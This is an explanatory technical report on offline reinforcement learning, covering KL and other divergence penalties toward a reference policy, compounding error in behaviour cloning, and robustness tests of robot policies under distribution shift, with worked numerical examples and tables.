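# Reference-policy regularisation in offline reinforcement learning under distribution shift

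## What does it mean to keep a policy close to a reference policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make sequences of decisions by scoring their outcomes. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed record of past decisions. Most offline methods add a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour moves away from a reference, usually an imitation of whoever made the record. The meaning of "close" depends on whose behaviour serves as the reference, how distance is measured, and whether the comparison covers single decisions or the whole course of events that follows from them.

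### States, actions and returns

Suppose a car logs one driver's commute for a year. Ten times a second, it records the state (speed, position in the lane and distance to the car ahead), the driver's action with the wheel and pedals, and the next state. Somebody then assigns each step a numerical reward, such as +1 for smooth progress or −1,000 for a collision. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, when a car 30 metres ahead is slowing, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to holding speed.

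The return is the total reward over an episode, here one trip. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full penalty. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this setup as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

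An online learner can correct its mistakes by acting. If it overestimates the value of swerving around a lorry, it can try the swerve on a test track and lower its estimate after seeing the result. An offline learner has only a log of what a driver did. If the driver always braked for lorries, the log contains no swerves, so the estimate goes uncorrected until the finished policy drives a real car. Levine and colleagues describe this as a problem of "what if" questions, because a policy must act differently from the driver to outperform them, but the data only record what the driver did.

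Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the boundary using the support of a state, which is the set of actions whose share of the logged decisions in that state exceeds a small threshold. A state that never occurs in the log has empty support. An action outside the support may still be good, and Ni and colleagues stress that its absence reflects missing knowledge. They argue that heavy caution has a drawback when the policy will keep learning after release, because an action with almost no probability is hard to recover later. The classical offline setting has no later learning stage, which is why most of its methods treat unknown actions as bad.

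### Three policies that papers often merge

The behaviour policy is the rule the driver actually followed. Nobody can observe that rule directly, so the reference policy is a model of it, usually learned by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the driver's action from the state. The new policy is the one being trained. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the learned imitation the "cloned policy" to distinguish it from the behaviour policy, but many papers use one symbol for both.

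The distinction matters most when several people produced the logs. Wu and colleagues define the behaviour policy as the frequency of each action given the state in the pooled data, which is defined however many people produced the data. If half the drivers in a fleet brake early for a junction and half brake late, the pooled behaviour policy is an even mixture that no single driver follows. Real drivers also react to things that happened a few seconds earlier, which is why Ni and colleagues let the behaviour policy depend on the whole history. A clone conditioned only on the current state averages over those histories.

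The log alone is not enough because the standard penalty uses the behaviour policy's probability for actions that the new policy proposes, and some of those actions never occur in the log. A clone of the behaviour policy can estimate their probabilities, but these estimates are extrapolations, and they are least reliable for the actions the penalty is meant to control.

Below, the reference policy is an imitation of the demonstrator unless stated otherwise. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), however, use the term in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* for a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. Closeness to that copy limits the size of each update but indicates little about the policy's distance from the data.

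### The regularised objective

Write π for the new policy, π_ref for the reference, and β for a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The objective is to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · KL(π(·|sₜ), π_ref(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, so β is a price in reward per nat.

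For a single decision with known Q-values the problem has an exact solution. Fix a state s and maximise Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − β · KL(π, π_ref). The best policy is

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one substitution, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out: the penalised objective equals β log Z(s) − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

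When a trip has many steps, the formula applies to each step separately, because the Q-values depend on how the policy acts later. Algorithms therefore alternate between estimating Q and improving the policy. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply the penalty. One applies it only when choosing the current action. The other also subtracts it in the Q-value, which lowers the value of actions that lead to divergence later. In both, Q is estimated from the log, so the exponential also acts on its errors.

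In the earlier example of the slowing car, the reference policy brakes with probability 0.9 and holds speed with probability 0.1. The estimated Q-value of holding speed is one point higher than that of braking.

| β | New probability of holding speed | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.858 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

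When β is large, the policy is almost the same as the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest Q-value among those the reference gives nonzero probability. An action with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its Q-value, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. This protection is weaker in practice because a clone built as a bell curve over steering angles, for example, gives every angle a nonzero probability.

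Only the ratio of Q to β matters, so a β that works for one reward scale does not carry over to another. Notation also varies between papers. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (2023) multiplies Q by β in the exponent, so a large β lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

The regularisation strength has to be chosen empirically. Wu and colleagues found that it had a significant effect on results in simulated locomotion tasks. They tried five values for each variant and kept the one that scored best when the policy ran in the simulator. A hospital or carmaker that has only logged data cannot choose the strength this way.

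A trained network does not always reach the formula's optimum. *Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on toy problems in which the logged actions form a spiral and the reward rises along it. One expressive policy reproduced the spiral under a strong penalty but became unstable as the penalty weakened. A simpler policy stayed comparatively stable but failed to capture the spiral's shape. Both problems came from how the networks represent and optimise a policy, not from the formula.

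### Measuring the distance

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(π, π_ref), the version in the objective, becomes large when the new policy favours actions that are rare under the reference, and infinite when it uses one the reference excludes. KL(π_ref, π) becomes large when the new policy neglects actions that are common under the reference. A policy can therefore drop one of the demonstrator's habits with only a limited increase in the first divergence, but it must cover all of them to keep the second small.

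If drivers in a log pass a parked van on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that always passes on the left has a KL(π, π_ref) of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref, π) is infinite. Making a policy cover both habits can do harm when the policy is too simple to represent them separately. A single bell curve over steering angles that must cover left and right puts much of its probability in the middle, where the van is. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* shows this effect in a one-decision problem, where bell-shaped policies fitted for coverage tended to produce actions outside the data.

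The reversed penalty also has a different optimum. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) give it for a single choice as β · π_ref / (λ − reward), with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. With the Q-values of the slowing-car example in place of the reward and β = 0.1, braking keeps a probability of about 9%, compared with 0.04% under the standard penalty. Tang and Munos also show that a common way of coding the penalty for language models can unintentionally produce gradients for the reversed divergence. In their small experiments, training with these gradients converged to the reversed penalty's optimum.

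The reversed form is convenient in offline work because estimating it takes samples from the reference, and the log already consists of the demonstrator's samples. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it for this reason. The objective in Doo and colleagues rewards the new policy for giving high probability to logged actions, which is equivalent to penalising the same divergence, up to a constant, and needs no clone. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref, π) "reverse", while *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* calls it "forward", so the formula is a more reliable guide than the label.

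Two other common measures are total variation and chi-squared divergence. Total variation is ½ Σₐ |π(a) − π_ref(a)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions, so it never exceeds one. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2). Chi-squared divergence is Σₐ (π(a) − π_ref(a))² / π_ref(a). Because it divides by the reference probability, the same difference in probability adds more to the divergence when the action is rare under the reference policy.

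A new policy brakes half the time and holds speed half the time. The first column compares it with the reference used so far, and the second compares it with a more cautious driver who holds speed one time in a thousand.

| Measure | Reference 0.9 / 0.1 | Reference 0.999 / 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(new, reference) | 0.51 nats | 2.76 nats |
| KL(reference, new) | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.499 |
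| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 249 |

When holding speed became a hundred times rarer under the reference, total variation barely changed, KL(new, reference) rose about fivefold, and chi-squared rose by a factor of 140. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain the difference between KL and chi-squared by writing both in terms of the log-ratio of probabilities. For large ratios, the KL penalty grows linearly with the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

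All these measures penalise differences in frequency, even among actions the data cover well. If a log came from a driver who chose uniformly among ten safe routes, a policy that always takes the fastest one incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, uses this case to argue for constraints that only require the policy to stay within the support.

### Actions or occupancy

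So far the comparison has covered one decision in one state. The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

where the indicator 1{…} is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one. Multiply each value by the reward for that state and action, add up, and the result is the return, scaled by (1 − γ). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward that depends on state and action.

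An action penalty compares action probabilities in the states visited. An occupancy penalty compares the two occupancy measures, so it also reflects changes in how often each state is visited. For example, a car starts in its lane and can drift onto the shoulder, with no way back. It drifts with probability 0.001 per step under the reference policy and 0.01 under the new policy. The policies' action distributions differ by only 0.014 nats in the lane and are identical on the shoulder, but with γ = 0.99 the shoulder takes up 9% of the reference's occupancy and 50% of the new policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulator of diabetes patients, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step ends with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. If γ = 0, only the first decision counts and the two penalties coincide.

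The occupancy penalty is harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs, using fresh runs of the new policy in a simulator. They study faulty rewards in online training, where such runs are available. An offline learner must estimate the new policy's occupancy from the log or from a learned model of the world, and the estimate is weakest where the log has little data.

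### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur in use. It can begin with new actions, as when a driving policy overtakes on a road where the recorded driver never did. This matters even during training, because the learner has to estimate a Q-value for overtaking. The new action then leads to states absent from the data, such as being in the oncoming lane at 90 km/h. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the two shifts by when they cause problems, with action shift corrupting value estimates during training and state shift appearing at deployment. Limiting action shift tends to limit state shift, though how much depends on how far one unusual action can take the car from the recorded states.

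The world can also change after the data is logged. Snow changes how the brakes work, a new speed limit changes the reward, and a new camera changes what the policy observes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "distributional shift" for such changes, whether in the starting states, the observations, the execution of the policy, the dynamics or the reward. When a policy reaches regions with little logged data, they call it a data coverage problem. Most offline work uses the term for both, as does the rest of this report, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. In the paper's grid-world experiments, which used online algorithms, the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, so a good result under one change is poor evidence about another.

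A penalty on distance from the reference policy addresses new actions directly and new states indirectly, but it does not account for changes in the environment itself. For example, suppose the reference policy was learned from a driver on dry asphalt. A policy that copies it exactly has zero divergence on an icy road, yet it brakes as late as the driver did.

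## How does an imitator behave in situations its demonstrators never met?

An imitator, a policy trained by behaviour cloning, learns only from the states its demonstrator reached. When it is deployed, its own actions can lead it to states unlike any in the log. If the imitator is the reference policy, its behaviour in those states also affects what the penalty measures.

### From one mistake to many

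*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses a racing game to illustrate the problem. A person drives several laps while a program records each screen image with the steering angle. A linear model learns to predict the angle from the image. Its errors on held-out images are close to its training errors, so it has not just memorised the laps, yet it leaves the track three or four times a lap. Training on more laps from the same person does not fix this.

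If the model steers a little too wide on a bend, the car ends up nearer the edge than the person usually drove, where the view resembles few of the training images. The next prediction is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. Errors don't build up this way in an image classifier, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

Compounding error can also leave a policy stuck. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an imitator trained on a planning program's decisions to play Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the imitator had no example of how to get free when it ended up right against one, and it often stayed there.

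### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon, which is the number T of decisions in an episode. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let εₜ be the probability that the imitator picks a different action at step t, in the states the demonstrator reaches, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps. The bound follows from three observations:

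1. Until its first mistake, the imitator acts exactly as the demonstrator would and so meets the same states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that mistake the imitator may be in states without data. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which is T − t + 1 in total and never more than T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σₜ εₜ · T, which equals T²ε.

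With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is equivalent to failing at every step. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be only Tε = 1. The bound is so high because the same average error rate is possible wherever the errors fall. An imitator that always gets the first decision wrong, but would get the other 99 right in the demonstrator's states, also has an error rate of 1%. If it cannot recover from that first mistake, it fails at all 100 steps.

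Errors do less damage when they are evenly spread. The table is based on the assumption that the error rate is the same at every step and that the imitator never recovers from its first mistake.

| ε | T | Mistakes if they did not compound | Expected steps off course | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |

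In the last two rows, doubling the length of the trip almost quadruples the time off course. In real tasks the harm is often smaller, because the effects of many mistakes fade. Bagnell suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the episode.

### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The imitator then drives, and the demonstrator labels each state the imitator reaches with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new imitator on all of it and repeats the cycle. If the imitator tends to drift towards the edge of the road, the data soon contain the demonstrator's corrections for that position.

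In this analysis, ε is now the error rate on the states the imitator itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with an episode that the demonstrator controls throughout, then gives the imitator control of one more step at a time. Each added step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

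For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this gives an extra cost of 3 if a mistake takes at most three steps to correct. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is as large as T and the bound returns to 100. DAgger therefore reduces the growth to linear in T only when the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes. The guarantee also requires a policy class that can fit the demonstrator's corrections. According to Bagnell, either the growing dataset becomes too hard to fit with small error, or one of the policies trained along the way makes only about Tε mistakes.

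Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart can fall. They collected about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the DAgger policy never fell off. The purely supervised imitator did not improve with more human laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer queries and a setting where a partly trained policy can act safely. Offline reinforcement learning usually has neither, so the question is how much of the quadratic growth can be avoided with a fixed log and no new labels.

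### Does a long horizon have to hurt?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the horizon penalty under certain conditions. Their imitator minimises the log loss, which is log(1/p) for each logged action, where p is the probability the imitator gave to that action. Summed over an episode, this loss measures how well the imitator predicts the entire sequence of decisions. For a deterministic demonstrator, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

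8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the largest possible return. The horizon does not appear. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrated trips, and a trip earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. With 95% confidence, the imitator's arrival rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

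The proof uses the probability that the imitator and demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same in the demonstrator's episodes as in the imitator's, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. A guarantee on the logged episodes therefore also holds for the imitator's own episodes. This result is consistent with the quadratic bound because the log loss controls the share of episodes that contain any mistake, whereas the quadratic bound starts from the average error per step. An error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean one mistake in every episode, or 100 mistakes in one episode out of a hundred.

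If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows linearly. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this for all policy classes, even if it can query the demonstrator. Linear growth requires the policy to share its parameters across time steps, as almost all neural policies do. With a separate policy for each step, the loss again grows quadratically under such rewards, and DAgger keeps its advantage. When the demonstrator acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss, scaled for episode length, stayed flat or fell slightly as episodes lengthened.

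With human data, the condition most likely to fail is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when it fails. If the best candidate differs from the demonstrator by a small squared distance d, measured over the distribution of whole episodes, training with the log loss can return a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator is of order d · T. They prove that any objective that sums a per-step loss can suffer this growth. Another estimator avoids it, but needs a min-max optimisation that they consider impractical.

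A class of policies that use only the current image cannot include a driver who reacts to something seen five seconds ago. For logs of human decisions, the horizon-free guarantee is therefore best read as an ideal case.

### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found a harder case, although its conditions seem to make imitation easy. The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the states and actions are continuous, such as positions and steering angles. The systems are exponentially stable both on their own and under the demonstrator's control, meaning that the effect of a small push shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

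They nevertheless construct a family of such problems in which the imitator's error when it acts on its own is at least about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, up to a constant and until the error reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. The result covers every "simple" imitator, meaning one whose average action is a smooth function of the current state and whose random noise, if any, has the same distribution in every state.

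The proof uses two possible worlds that the learner cannot tell apart from its data. Each world has its own dynamics and its own demonstrator, who keeps that world stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well destabilises one of the worlds, where its small errors feed back and grow. This holds for any training method, so the result also covers offline reinforcement learning, even when the learner knows the reward.

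The two results differ mainly in what counts as a match. With a few discrete actions, an imitator can choose exactly the demonstrator's action and can complete an episode without any disagreement, but with steering angles it is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that a learner estimates from n exact samples. The average error can fall to about 1/n while the probability of an exact match at a new point remains zero. The probability of any disagreement, which Foster and colleagues control, then never shrinks. Rounding angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can grow exponentially.

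The exponential result is a worst case over specially built systems, so it rules out a general guarantee for simple imitators but does not imply that imitation will fail on a particular robot. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and a longer horizon did not hurt performance there. For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in the worst case, no learner that sees only the demonstrator's data can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it uses.

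### Playing actions in chunks and adding noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common robotics practices to which these results do not apply, because each relaxes a different assumption.

In action chunking, the policy observes the state once, outputs a sequence of actions and executes them without observing the state again. When a system is stable on its own, small errors fade while the chunk runs, whereas frequent corrections from a flawed policy can amplify them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the policy's error when it runs is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrator's data, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The guarantee applies only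 if the policy executes the chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts eight actions, executes one and then predicts again. In a simulated tool-hanging task, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks.

The guarantee requires the system to be stable without feedback. A robot arm that receives target positions for its hand often meets this requirement, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target. A car on a motorway does not, because it keeps drifting if the wheel stays slightly off-centre.

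For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the actions the machine carries out during some demonstrations, but record the actions the demonstrator intended. The data then include examples of the demonstrator correcting small deviations. Their proof assumes smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can recover from small disturbances.

Recording the noisy actions would add errors to the labels. Some runs stay undisturbed because disturbing every run would shift the average path, leaving an error that more data cannot remove. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that collect data over several rounds. In a humanoid task, it was more reliable than DAgger.

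Noise has to be added during data collection, so an old log cannot be given it afterwards. Some logs may already contain enough variation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning has limited compounding error when the demonstrator's trajectories are sufficiently spread out and the demonstrator's control keeps the system stable. A driving log with many small slips and corrections can therefore be more useful for imitation than one in which the driver never leaves the centre of the lane.

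### Cues that only accompany the right action

The bounds so far treat errors as small inaccuracies. An imitator can also rely on a cue that accompanies the right action in the log but does not explain it, an error called causal confusion.

Suppose a driver switches between accelerator and brake 20 times in 10,000 recorded steps. The rule "press the same pedal as in the previous step" predicts the driver's actions with a 0.2% error rate. A policy that follows this rule and starts on the accelerator never brakes. More data from the same driver would leave the error rate just as low. The problem appears only when the previous pedal is no longer correlated with what caused the driver's choices, either because the policy now produces the previous actions itself or because someone deliberately changes the scene.

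The risk is greater when the true cause is missing from the data. The planner that played Super Mario Bros. had access to the game's full internal state, but its imitator saw only features of the screen, so it had to use whatever visible cues correlated with the planner's decisions.

Several recent robot tests deliberately change the scene. Most use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The policies tested are mainly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements and learn largely from demonstrations. In the standard benchmark, the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in object positions, so an object's usual position predicts the right movement almost as well as seeing the object does.

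Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, separated these cues. When they replaced the salad dressing named in the instruction with a can of soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. The well-known models OpenVLA and π0 score above 90% on the standard tests, but they never succeeded once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. The newer π0.5 still succeeded some of the time up to about 0.4 units.

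Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *LIBERO-Plus* when they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. Causal confusion would produce this result, but the tests measure only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a policy that relies on an object's position from one that has memorised the whole movement.

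### How much robot policies lose when conditions change

Fei and colleagues also measured ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of them.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
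| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Some of the camera changes are large, placing the camera up to twice as far from the scene, so those rows partly reflect a demanding test. Changing the arm's starting pose was among the most damaging changes. It is also the change most closely related to compounding error, because a slightly wrong movement could also bring the arm into an unusual pose.

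Under viewpoint changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a second camera on the robot's wrist, while a version without that camera scored 16.8%. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view changes less when somebody moves the main camera.

More varied data also helped, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Average success across all the changes reached 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on the original demonstrations. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under viewpoint changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under new starting poses. The extra runs came from the same procedure that generated the test scenes, so the gain mostly reflects wider coverage and is weak evidence that the model can handle new kinds of change.

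Later policies have narrowed the gap on this benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, which scores 98.2% in the original scenes. That policy reached 96.2% with altered starting poses, so learned policies can largely overcome the weakness that extra data barely reduced in 2025. Viewpoint changes and large object rearrangements remained difficult.

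A broader test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave lower scores. It ran seven policies under 22 disturbances at three strengths, with 93,800 runs including the undisturbed ones. Depending on the policy, success was between 79% and 97% in normal conditions and averaged between 40% and 63% under disturbance. π0.5 was the best policy in both conditions, but its success fell from 97% to 63%, so it did not repeat its much higher LIBERO-Plus score on a different set of disturbances.

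Success depended heavily on the kind of disturbance. Averaged over the seven policies, it fell to 33% of its normal level when part of the camera image was blocked, 39% when the reported position of the robot's hand contained errors, and 78% when an irrelevant object was added. Delayed commands did more harm than dropped ones for every policy. Some policies failed suddenly as a disturbance grew. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success under mild motion blur and 36% under medium blur, but only 0.5% under strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels.

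OpenVLA-OFT evidently responds to language, but not reliably to the words that name the task. Fei and colleagues found that it did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, its success fell to 0.5% of its normal level, even at the mildest setting.

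## How do offline methods keep a policy near its data, and why must they?

Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator's mistakes along with their skill. Offline reinforcement learning can outperform the demonstrator because it also estimates Q-values and favours actions with high estimates. These estimates are least reliable for actions the demonstrator rarely or never took, and a policy that relies on them for such actions can do far worse than the demonstrator.

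### Extrapolation error

Most algorithms learn Q-values by bootstrapping, which means that the training target for one state includes the current estimate for the next. For a logged step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the target is

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The log contains s, the driver's action, r and s′, but it may not contain π(s′), the action the new policy would take next. If the driver braked at s′ and the new policy would swerve, Q(s′, swerve) is the network's output for an input unlike any it trained on. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

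The policy picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it tends to pick overestimated ones. If it picked actions at random, errors in both directions might roughly cancel. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 on average, and with a hundred actions it is about 2.5. Bootstrapping carries this excess into earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 10 too high raises the target one step earlier by 9.9. It raises the value 100 steps earlier by about 3.7 if the policy leads from that state to the overestimated action.

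The error can occur even when the demonstrations are perfect. Fujimoto and colleagues show this in a problem with two states and two actions, A and B. Action A earns 1 in the first state and leads to the second, where B earns nothing and leads back. The log contains only these two steps, which are optimal. A learner that estimates an action's value by averaging over logged examples of that action has only one example of each, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.99, these values are about 50.25 for A and 49.75 for B. The learner therefore always picks A, even in the second state, where A earns nothing.

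### The original experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested an algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one network to estimate Q-values and a second to output the action with the highest estimate. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three settings they trained new DDPG agents without any access to the simulator, using five random seeds:

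- **Final buffer:** the log held everything another DDPG agent had done in one million training steps, with large random noise added to its actions for wide coverage.
- **Concurrent:** two agents trained side by side on the same growing log, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it.
- **Imitation:** the log held one million steps from a fully trained agent.

In all three settings the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The concurrent setting is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the gap still appeared in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

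Missing actions were one of several causes. When outcomes are partly random, a few logged examples give a distorted picture of what usually follows. A network also fits best where the log is dense, which may not be where the new policy goes. Broad coverage can solve the problem on small tasks. DDPG, for example, learned to swing up a pendulum and control a two-jointed arm from 5,000 random steps. On Atari games, which have a short list of possible actions, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the existing algorithms still performed worse than the policy that had produced the data.

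### What a penalty does to a mistaken estimate

In one state, the reference policy brakes with probability 0.70, holds speed with probability 0.299 and swerves with probability 0.001. The estimated Q-values are 1 for braking, 1 for holding speed and a mistaken 10 for swerving. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

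| β | New probability of swerving | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 89% | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 6.9 |

The penalty discourages swerving without forbidding it. Moving all the probability to an action with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p), which is 6.9β here. Once the estimate for swerving exceeds the estimates for the other actions by more than about 6.9β, the policy gives swerving most of the probability. The penalty grows only logarithmically as p shrinks, so for an action a thousand times rarer it is only 6.9β larger.

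Even a moderate shift can be harmful. If swerving has a true value of −100, then at β = 2 the policy's estimated value rises from about 1.0 to 1.7 while its true value falls from 0.9 to −7.3. Raising β to 4 keeps the probability of swerving below 1% but also limits real improvements. For example, if holding speed were truly better than braking by 1, its probability would rise only from 30% to about 35%.

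### Divergence penalties

The most direct methods subtract a distance from the policy's objective. BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic), the framework of Wu and colleagues, measures the distance to a clone in each logged state. TD3+BC is simpler. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, describe it as a blend of TD3, a later relative of DDPG, with a behaviour-cloning loss. For each logged state s and action a, it maximises

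Q(s, π(s)) − α · (π(s) − a)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This needs no clone, because it measures the distance to the logged action itself.

Both methods give an unfamiliar action a finite penalty, which a large enough error in Q can outweigh. With the squared distance, the penalty depends on how far the action lies from the logged one. A slightly sharper turn therefore gets almost no penalty, even if no driver ever made it and it takes the car off the road.

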